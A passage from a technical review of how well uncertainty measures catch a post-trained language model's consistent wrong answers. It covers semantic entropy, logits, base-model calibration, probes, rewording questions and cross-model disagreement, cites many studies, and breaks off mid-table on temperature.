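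The same paper also tested the model's probability of answering "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. For Qwen2-7B, this signal had an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 on three ordinary sets of questions and claims, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception will both repeat and endorse it, so asking the question in a different form doesn't help much.

On ordinary questions, semantic entropy still works with post-trained models. Its AUROC of 0.91–0.92 on TriviaQA applies only to inconsistent errors, but when Farquhar and colleagues counted all errors, it still averaged 0.790 for chat and instruction-following models. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting a small model's errors on GSM8K math problems. They compared short final answers extracted from the replies, which avoids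 much of the difficulty of grouping long texts.

Pishehvar and colleagues also warn that a high AUROC can be misleading. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy at first seemed to work well, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question worked equally well, so sampling the model had added nothing. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution, so it did provide information about the model's own uncertainty there. Few studies of semantic entropy include a comparison with question difficulty, and some good results on trivia may partly reflect how obscure the questions are.

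TruthfulQA therefore overstates how badly these detectors do in everyday use. Their failures on it still matter, because a user who shares the misconception has no reason to question the answer. Confident errors also have sources other than misconceptions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when other tests show that they can answer correctly.

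### Evidence from newer models

There appear to be no published single-cluster rates for open-ended answers from the frontier models of 2026. The available measurements use multiple-choice questions, which avoid the grouping problem because two answers agree if they pick the same option. Multiple-choice questions also make agreement more likely, since a model can only choose from a short list. The table shows four results from studies that used different standards of agreement.

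| Model | Questions | Agreement required | Share of questions that met it | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Law school admission test | 5 of 5 | 92.8% | About 1% at most |
| GPT-4.1 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 80% of 50 | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 80% of 10 | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Graduate-level and legal exams | 8 of 8, with the options reordered | 80.9% | 21.5% |

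The first row comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which describes frontier models' errors on this test as deterministic and says that a wrong answer usually appears in all five samples. The results for GPT-5 don't fit that description. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions, and majority voting corrected 18 of those errors, so its samples disagreed on most of the questions it first got wrong. GPT-5 answered about 960 questions unanimously, and at most ten of those answers were wrong.

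Results on harder questions are very different. Ding collected the GPT-4.1 results from 18 students, who each ran the models with their own prompts. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of entries, compared with 62% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but was slightly less accurate overall. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Opus 4.7's answers also agreed with each other more than those of the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 but were a little less accurate, though that comparison covers only 48 questions.

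Ding mentions post-training as a possible cause but didn't test it, and two other things inflate the figures. Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. A few of the questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which would cause some correct answers to be counted as repeated errors.

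In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), unanimous answers to medical questions were wrong much more often on a harder test. On three standard medical tests, all eight answers to a question agreed for 55–59% of the questions, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, the answers were unanimous for 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A hospital that had checked the method only on the easier tests would have greatly underestimated how often unanimous answers were wrong on MedXpertQA.

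*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on reworded versions of the same questions. In 5.2% of 23,170 cases, the models were highly consistent and wrong. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the wrong answer was identical across all three rewordings. The rate of consistent, wrong answers was somewhat higher for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5.5. The 5.2% is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what proportion of the models' errors a consistency check would miss.

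Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They asked six commercial and open models 1,700 difficult questions eight times each, mostly with the models set to reason only briefly. When the options stayed in the same order, GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option all eight times on 82.0% of questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 83.0%, but GLM-5.3-Flash did so on only 42.1%. Recent models therefore differ widely in how much their answers vary, as Liu found with older and smaller models.

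Song and colleagues also reordered the options between requests, so that a preference for one position would not look like consistency. GPT-6.1-sol, in the last row of the table, was wrong on 21.5% of the questions it answered unanimously, or about 296 questions. When asked each question once, with the options in their original order, it chose a wrong option on 485. A check that flagged every disagreement would therefore have missed roughly three in five of the model's errors. By the formula above, even a perfect ranking of the questions with disagreement would give an AUROC of only about 0.66.

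## Does the model still hold a doubt that its answers no longer show?

Even if a model answers "York" ten times in a row to the question about the clockmaker from Hull, it may process that question differently from one about the capital of France. If so, a developer could look for doubt in the model's internal numbers instead of the spread of its answers. Doubt here means an internal quantity that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong.

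A model can give the same wrong answer ten times for at least three reasons. The first is hidden doubt. The base model would have named several towns, and post-training made the most likely one so probable that the model now always gives it, but left traces of the uncertainty inside the model. The second is false belief. If the training text keeps repeating that Varley came from York, the base model also answers York nearly every time, so post-training had no doubt to hide. The third is a prompt-dependent error, where the model correctly answers Hull to the plain question but answers York when other text surrounds it. Someone with access to the model and its base version could tell these cases apart, but a user who sees only the ten answers can't.

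| Explanation | Base model's answers | Inside the post-trained model | Answers to another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden doubt | Several towns | Unlike a well-known fact | York, or several towns |
| False belief | York | Like a well-known fact | York |
| Prompt-dependent error | Hull, or a mixture | Traces of Hull | Hull |

It is also possible that training has erased the doubt. This would be the case if the base model names several towns but the post-trained model's internals look the same as they do for a well-known fact. No measurement on the post-trained model could then recover the doubt.

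### What is left in the token probabilities

Token entropy takes the least compute to check because it needs only one answer. Suppose the model writes "He came from York", and at the last word it gave York a probability of 97% and Hull 3%. Ten samples will all name York about 74% of the time, but the probabilities still show the 3% for Hull, and the entropy at that word is 0.13 nats.

But wording also adds entropy. If the model was equally likely to begin with "He" or "Varley", the first word contributes 0.69 nats. Averaged over four words, the token entropy is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a model that is certain of York. The doubt about the town raises the average by less than 0.04, and a slightly different phrasing could easily change it by more.

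Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the 40% of TruthfulQA questions where Qwen3-14B's ten answers all fell into one group, which is about as strong a signal as this example would suggest. With roughly 316 such questions, the margin of error is about ±0.06. On the questions with varied answers, the AUROC was 0.587, so token entropy is about equally weak whether or not the answers agree.

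In half of TruthfulQA's 24 categories, right answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones, so a developer who relied on entropy there would check the wrong answers less often. Under a stricter way of marking the answers, the signal was also weaker in the larger of the two Qwen3 models that Liu compared, with an AUROC of 0.537 at 4 billion parameters and 0.490 at 14 billion. Entropy did much better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.724, but the length of the reply alone scored 0.849 on the same problems, and adding entropy to length brought almost no improvement.

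Liu explains the surviving signal by arguing that DPO narrows the answers more than it narrows the token probabilities. In the Mistral-7B models, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66% of the base value. This is weak support, because the 0.603 comes from Qwen, while the 66% comes from a model whose answers all agreed on only 4% of questions and so had barely collapsed. The figure also doesn't separate entropy about facts from entropy about phrasing. Other models keep far less entropy. The drop in branching factor that Yang and Holtzman measured in Llama models corresponds to a fall from about 2.5 to 0.18 nats, which leaves 7%.

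A practical advantage of token entropy is that it can be computed through a public interface if the provider returns token probabilities. Liu, writing in March 2026, names OpenAI and Anthropic as providers that do, but doesn't specify models. Access may differ between models from the same provider, so developers should check the current documentation. Interfaces that return probabilities often include only the few most likely tokens, so the computed entropy is approximate.

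### Raw scores instead of probabilities

The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Hull, York and Leeds give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, proposed that the discarded level is a clue to what the model has learned. Earlier work on classifiers had found higher logits for inputs that resembled the training data.

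Their method samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does, then replaces the probabilities with logits. The uncertainty of an answer in group *C* is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C}\;\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} z_t$$

where *n* is the number of samples, *T<sub>x</sub>* the number of tokens in answer *x*, and *z<sub>t</sub>* the logit of the token chosen at step *t*. Dividing by all *n* samples, including those outside the group, makes a smaller group more uncertain. If the average logit is 20, a group with six of ten answers scores −12 and a unanimous group scores −20. When every sample agrees, only the logits matter. Two unanimous answers with average logits of 24 and 17 both have a semantic entropy of 0, but Semantic Energy ranks the second as more doubtful.

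Ma and colleagues tested this on two post-trained models, using TriviaQA and a set of Chinese factual questions. The table covers only questions on which all samples agreed, so semantic entropy scores 0.5 by definition.

| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 |
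| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 |

Across all questions, including those with varied answers, the AUROC rose from 0.70–0.77 with semantic entropy to 0.75–0.81. The gain is consistent, but the comparison doesn't isolate its cause. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so ordinary token probabilities might have separated the unanimous answers just as well. The study also didn't test base models, so it's unclear whether post-training hid the uncertainty in the logits or whether that signal was always this weak.

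Ma and colleagues concede a more basic problem, which is that training does not force the overall level of the logits to mean anything. The training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. Ma and colleagues attribute the level's usefulness to side effects of how developers initialize and regularize the network, which makes it hard to predict which models the method will work on. The method also can't be used through most commercial interfaces, because the log-probabilities they return don't preserve the level.

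### Recovering the base model's confidence

The most direct test for hidden doubt compares a post-trained model with its base model. The first method in *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the base model read the post-trained model's answer and uses the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence estimate. On TriviaQA, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 and Olmo2-7B's from 0.21 to 0.03.

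That shows that the base model has better-calibrated confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues had already found by sampling. It doesn't show that the post-trained model has kept any of it. For that, Tan and colleagues built a second version that works from the post-trained model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to its output. They proceeded in three steps:

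1. Run both models on the same questions and answers, and record each model's last hidden state at every token.
2. Fit a linear map that turns the post-trained model's states into the base model's. This step uses no information about which answers are right.
3. For a new answer, apply the map, pass the result through the base model's output layer, and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

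The third step doesn't run the base model, but its linear map did nearly as well. Across three models and five sets of questions, the average calibration error was 0.37 for the post-trained models' own probabilities, 0.16 with the base model and 0.19 with the map. If post-training had erased the doubt about a particular answer, the map would have had nothing to recover it from. A map fitted on one set of questions worked equally well on others, so it wasn't just capturing how hard the training questions were.

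This is the best evidence that post-training hides some doubt without destroying it, but it concerns calibration, and finding errors requires discrimination. The Brier score is a partial check because it rewards both. It is the average squared gap between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On TriviaQA, the map gave Llama a Brier score of 0.185, while rescaling the model's own probabilities with a single number, chosen using an answer key, gave 0.170. The map may therefore have added little information about which trivia answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the map clearly did better than rescaling, scoring 0.150 against 0.202.

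BaseCal also wasn't tested separately on unanimous answers. If the base model is just as confident in the wrong answer, York, then recovering its confidence accurately won't reveal the error.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why a simple map can work. The researchers compared base and post-trained Llama and Mistral models on simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from a true statement into the processing of a false one to locate where each model's knowledge of the fact had its effect, and these locations hardly differed between base and post-trained models. They also looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama, a classifier based on the base model's direction was 81–99% accurate on the post-trained model's states, within four percentage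 points of a classifier based on the post-trained model's own direction.

So post-training leaves many of the model's internal mechanisms in place, at least for facts this simple. Researchers don't yet know what it changes to make the model more confident. Du and colleagues examined one possible cause, entropy neurons, which raise or lower a model's confidence much as temperature does, without changing which token is most likely. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

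### Does a probe read doubt or predict errors?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, and what it detects depends on what it was trained to predict. Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict the semantic entropy that sampling would give. But when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is 0, so the probe is trained to treat that answer as free of doubt. Liu suggests training this kind of predictor on the spread of the base model's answers instead. Training a probe to predict the base model's disagreement from the post-trained model's hidden states would test directly for hidden doubt.

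Most probes learn from correctness labels instead. In *The Confidence Manifold*, such probes had an AUROC of 0.80–0.97 across 11 models on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy did little better than chance. A simpler method averages a model's hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers, then classifies a new answer by which average its hidden state is closer to. In a suitably chosen subspace of two to eight dimensions, this works about as well as a trained probe.

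These results complicate the idea that models repeat TruthfulQA's misconceptions because they hold false beliefs. A model that had simply learned the misconceptions as facts should represent them like other facts. The training text may have contained both the misconception and its correction, and the model may have learned to tell them apart while still tending to repeat the misconception. But the experimenters applied the probes to right and wrong answers that they supplied, not to answers that the models wrote. A wrong answer that a model gives ten times out of ten may be much harder to separate from the truth than one taken from a list.

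The probe may also have learned what misconceptions sound like. When researchers trained it on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on three other sets of questions, its average AUROC fell to 0.39–0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set it did worse than chance. Training on several sets together raised the average to 0.73–0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, so errors on different subjects do seem to have something in common, but a probe trained on a single set of labels doesn't detect it.

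Two results suggest that the probes pick up more than a surface pattern. First, adding the learned direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it wrote answers lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than a point, so the learned direction affects what the model writes. Second, a method called CCS, which uses no correctness labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, scored 0.80 and 0.85 on the two 7-billion-parameter models compared, although it did little better than chance on the smallest GPT-2.

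Tan and colleagues' earlier study of consistent errors includes an experiment more relevant to them. It trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of each of the models' own answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four post-trained models and two question sets.

| Signal | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
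| Probe, other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Even on unfamiliar questions, a probe separates unanimous wrong answers from right ones well above chance, and clearly better than token probabilities. The model's internal states therefore differ between the two, but this doesn't establish that the model doubts its wrong answers. A probe would also score well if it detected that a question was about an obscure subject, where the model makes more errors of every kind. Pishehvar and colleagues found that question difficulty could account for apparent successes of semantic entropy on artificial arithmetic. The same control is needed here, which would mean training the probe on the question alone, before the model has answered, and measuring how much of the AUROC remains.

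The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants to flag errors, because a signal that correlates with error is useful as long as the correlation holds on new questions. The larger obstacles are that the developer needs labelled answers and access to the model's hidden states. In practice, that access requires either open weights or being the company that runs the model.

### When the model can give the right answer

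Prompt-dependent errors require a different experiment, because researchers first have to establish what the model can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly every time, asked them again after some unrelated introductory text, and measured how certain the model was when it got them wrong. They called the certain errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence".

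The introductions were mild, such as one that imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a test. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) added more natural prompts, including plain requests for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

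HACK counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer correctly in one reply using the most likely token at each step and in five more sampled at a temperature of 0.5. About two-thirds of TriviaQA questions met this test, as did just under a third of those in Natural Questions, a set taken from Google searches. The models then answered 4–14% of these known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt.

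To check that the model had the knowledge, the researchers steered it by adding the average difference between right and wrong answers to its hidden states. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, but only 5–7% on questions the model had never got right. The gap supports the classification, though most errors on known questions remained.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, 9–43% of the errors on known questions fell on the certain side of the threshold. These percentages are shares of the errors, so if 7% of known questions go wrong and a quarter of those errors are certain, fewer than 2% of known questions get a certain but wrong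 answer. "Certain" is relative to the threshold, so ten samples would not necessarily all have agreed.

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect on the share of Mistral's errors that were made with certainty. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the share rose from 11% to 23% on TriviaQA and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions. When it was measured by token probability, the share rose on TriviaQA but fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions.

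Some of the known answers may have been less secure than the test suggests. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, polar bear, a probability of 75% and Arctic fox 25%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so all five samples are right 59% of the time and the question often counts as known. A small change in the prompt could then change the answer, and the error would reflect a doubt that was already there but didn't show in the six agreeing answers. A stricter test would draw more samples, at a temperature of 1.

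Chance doesn't explain all of the high-certainty errors, however. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with semantic entropy and compared the high-certainty errors produced by different styles of natural prompt. Of all the high-certainty errors that either of two styles produced, 13–27% appeared under both, compared with 4–10% for randomly chosen errors. Changing the prompt can therefore bring back an answer that the model is able to give, but high-certainty errors are more likely than others to remain.

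## Can rewording the question or asking other models replace the lost signal?

Users of a commercial assistant usually can't examine its hidden states or run its base model, but they can reword the question or ask another company's model. Either might help, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer to one wording of a question may answer another wording correctly, and a model with different training may not make the same mistake.

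### The part of the uncertainty that one model can't show

Suppose three models answer the question about the clockmaker from Hull, and each gives the same answer every time. Two always answer York and one always answers Hull. Each model's semantic entropy is 0, but anyone who pools the answers finds a split of two to one. The entropy of the pooled answers is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{average spread within a model}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement between models}}$$

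Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the answer distribution of model *k*, *K* is the number of models, and *p̄* is the average of their distributions. For each of the two models that answer York, the KL divergence from the average is ln(3/2), or 0.41 nats. For the one that answers Hull, it is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The mean of the three is 0.64 nats, the same as the entropy of a two-to-one split.

| Answers of the three models | Within | Between | Total |
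|---|---|---|---|
| Always York, always York, always Hull | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Each York two-thirds of the time, otherwise Hull | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| All three always York | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The between-model part is the mutual information between the answer and the model that gave it, meaning how much you learn about the answer by finding out which model gave it. Knowing the model determines the answer in the top row but gives no information about it in the middle row. Samples from one model all come from the same *p<sub>k</sub>*, so they can only measure that model's own spread. Neither part can detect the case in the bottom row.

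Many papers call the within-model part "aleatoric" (due to chance) and the between-model part "epistemic" (due to missing knowledge). These names fit language models badly, because a model that hasn't learned where Varley came from may give a different town each time, and this missing knowledge then counts as "aleatoric". Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure.

### Rewording the question

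The same split works for one model and several wordings of a question, with each wording taking the place of a model. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used it to compare the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They drew 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, either all from one wording or divided among several. They turned the answers into vectors and used their variance, rather than entropy, as the uncertainty score. The table shows how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones.

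| Model | Questions | AUROC, one wording × 12 samples | AUROC, six wordings × 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording hardly helped the base model, even on Natural Questions, where it had plenty of room to improve. It helped the chat model on both datasets and closed about half the gap between the two models. This suggests that some of the chat model's confidence is specific to how a question is worded. It may answer York every time to "Which town did Varley come from?" and Hull every time to "Where was Varley born?", so it would look certain in ten samples of either wording.

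Cox and colleagues also report that differences between wordings account for a larger share of the variance in the chat model. With two wordings, the share was 38% in the chat model and 34% in the other model on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions. This is weaker evidence than the AUROCs because their formula assigns a share of 50% to any question on which all 12 answers are identical. A chat model probably has more such questions, which would raise its share. With six wordings, where they expect a share of 50% by chance, the two models differ by only about one percentage point.

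Rewording the question also helped with GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, six samples from six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, slightly better than 12 samples from one wording (0.835). Varying the wording therefore helped more than drawing extra samples, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

Rewording a question can only expose errors that depend on its wording, and most of the consistent errors that *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't depend on it. Changing the form of the answer doesn't help much either. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote two formal descriptions of what a program should do, either both in the same formal language or each in a different one. Using two languages lowered the rate of matching wrong descriptions from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

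### Asking a different model

Program code is a good test of disagreement between models, because a computer can run two programs and compare their outputs. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each write six programs for every problem in a set of easy contest problems. Among the problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, at least five shared the same wrong behavior 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When the six programs were a mix of three from each model, the figure was 6%. Any five matching programs in that mix must include some from both models, so the two models rarely made the same mistake.

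In the main tests, Wei and colleagues used 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models. They computed the semantic entropy of the pooled programs and accepted an answer only when the entropy was low. The table shows how many correct answers this check accepted when its threshold let through 5% of the wrong ones.

| Model | Correct answers accepted, alone | Correct answers accepted, with a partner | Partner |
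|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% | GLM4-9B |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% | Qwen3-8B |
| gpt-oss-20B | 41% | 60% | Qwen3-Coder-30B |

These are large gains for the same number of samples, but the partner model contributed some of the answers, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same programs. The correlations between entropy and correctness are less impressive. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had −0.74. Pairing the largest gpt-oss model with a smaller gpt-oss model barely changed the correlation (−0.67 to −0.68), as one would expect if models from one developer make similar mistakes.

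Sun and colleagues' "collaborative entropy" adds the average semantic entropy of several models to their divergence from the average distribution. With equal weights, it is the same quantity Wei and colleagues compute. On TriviaQA, adding the divergence raised the AUROC from 0.670 to 0.683 with two models and from 0.687 to 0.772 with three. But it didn't improve selective prediction. After the system declined the most doubtful fifth of the questions, accuracy on the remaining questions was 39.4% with or without the divergence. The third model also lowered the group's overall accuracy from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the two- and three-model results aren't directly comparable.

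Pooled entropy measures the uncertainty of a group of models, but a user usually wants to know whether to trust one model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore measured how much one model's answers differ from those of a panel. Using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared drawing ten samples from one model with drawing two from each of five. Sampling across models gave a higher average AUROC on each of the ten tasks, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on multi-step questions, questions about a supplied text, and translation. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

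Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, where the panel was most needed, the wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. The method worked best when a question had one right answer that the models phrased alike. On news summaries, where many different answers are good, disagreement between models was a poor sign of error. The gain was also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers there, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

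The other model can also read the answer instead of writing its own, which takes less compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores an answer by how low a probability a second model assigns to its tokens. If the second model would have written "Hull", it assigns "York" a low probability, which can be measured in one reading.

### Different models make the same mistakes

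All these methods assume that different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Ding did the same for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

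| Comparison | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models (Helm) | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models (HuggingFace) | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Ding's figures come from only 12 to 15 shared errors per pair, and the result for Opus could be chance. But his chance level accounts for each model's bias toward particular answer letters, so that bias doesn't explain the excess agreement. The models also tended to be confident in the errors they shared. Some of the agreement in both studies must come from some options being more tempting than others. This is still a problem for users, because a second model can expose an error only if it doesn't choose the same tempting wrong answer.

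Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed with each other more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

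$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Two models that each get 70% of four-option questions right would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 70%, *κ* is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Goel and colleagues calculated *κ* from the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their choices, and found that it rises as models become more capable.

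Different models also make correlated errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging *k* equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* is as accurate as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research and because surprising outcomes make all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

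The evidence from open-ended requests is more disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' replies to the same prompts, and warned that groups of models may lack real diversity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two replies to one prompt look similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the earlier paper treated as convergence. The replies in the earlier paper passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody can tell how unusual it is without human replies for comparison. These requests also have no wrong answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether models share errors.

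Shared errors reduce the accuracy of a vote among models more than they reduce the value of disagreement as a warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Flagging every question with any disagreement would catch nearly all the errors in that test, but it would also flag many questions that the best model answered correctly.

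Even a large panel of models leaves some errors undetected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. That is far more than expected from the correlations between pairs of models, and the excess remained when the panel included only one model per provider.

### What a second model is worth

Suppose a model answers each of 100 four-option questions several times, never changes its answer to any of them, and is right on 80. A second model is also right on 80 of the same questions. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would be right on 64 of the 80 questions the first model got right and 16 of the 20 it got wrong. It is more realistic to assume that both models find the same questions hard, so this example uses 72 and 8 instead. It also uses the Helm figure of 60% for how often two models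 that are both wrong on a question give the same answer.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the second model contradicts | 18.7 of 20 | 12.8 of 20 |
| Right answers that it contradicts | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Accuracy when the two agree | 98% | 91% |

Before the check, the odds that an answer was right were 4 to 1. Agreement from a second model would raise them to 48 to 1 if its errors were independent of the first model's, but raises them only to 10 to 1 when the two models share errors. The second model still contradicts almost two-thirds of the errors, and further samples from the first model would have revealed none of these. The 72 and 8 are assumptions, and the second model would probably do worse on popular misconceptions.

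Asking several models can take little extra computation, especially when their outputs have collapsed. If each model nearly always repeats itself, one answer from each shows almost all the disagreement, so this takes fewer samples than semantic entropy usually does. Wei and colleagues also built a system that tried small models first and called a 485-billion-parameter model only when the small models' programs disagreed or failed the sample tests. Using two small models instead of one raised the share of problems solved from 81.8% to 86.1% and increased total computation by about 8%.

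False alarms may be a bigger burden than the extra computation. In the shared-errors column, the second model's answers contradict about 21 of the first model's, 8 of which were right. Somebody has to check all 21, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

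## Does raising the temperature bring useful disagreement back?

Asking a second model takes extra work and produces false alarms. A simpler remedy is to raise the temperature, which usually makes one model's answers vary more. This helps only if it adds more disagreement where the model is likely to be wrong than where it is likely to be right. A program that replaced one answer in five with a random town would add disagreement both on questions the model can answer and on those it can't, which would make errors harder to find.

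### Temperature applied to whole answers

The effect is easiest to see if temperature acts on complete answers instead of tokens. A temperature of *T* raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 99% on a firm question and 90% on a shaky one, with the rest going to a single alternative in each case. At a temperature of 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often the shaky question would look more doubtful based on ten samples, counting a tie as half.

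| Temperature | Top answer, firm question | Top answer, shaky question | Correct ranking from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
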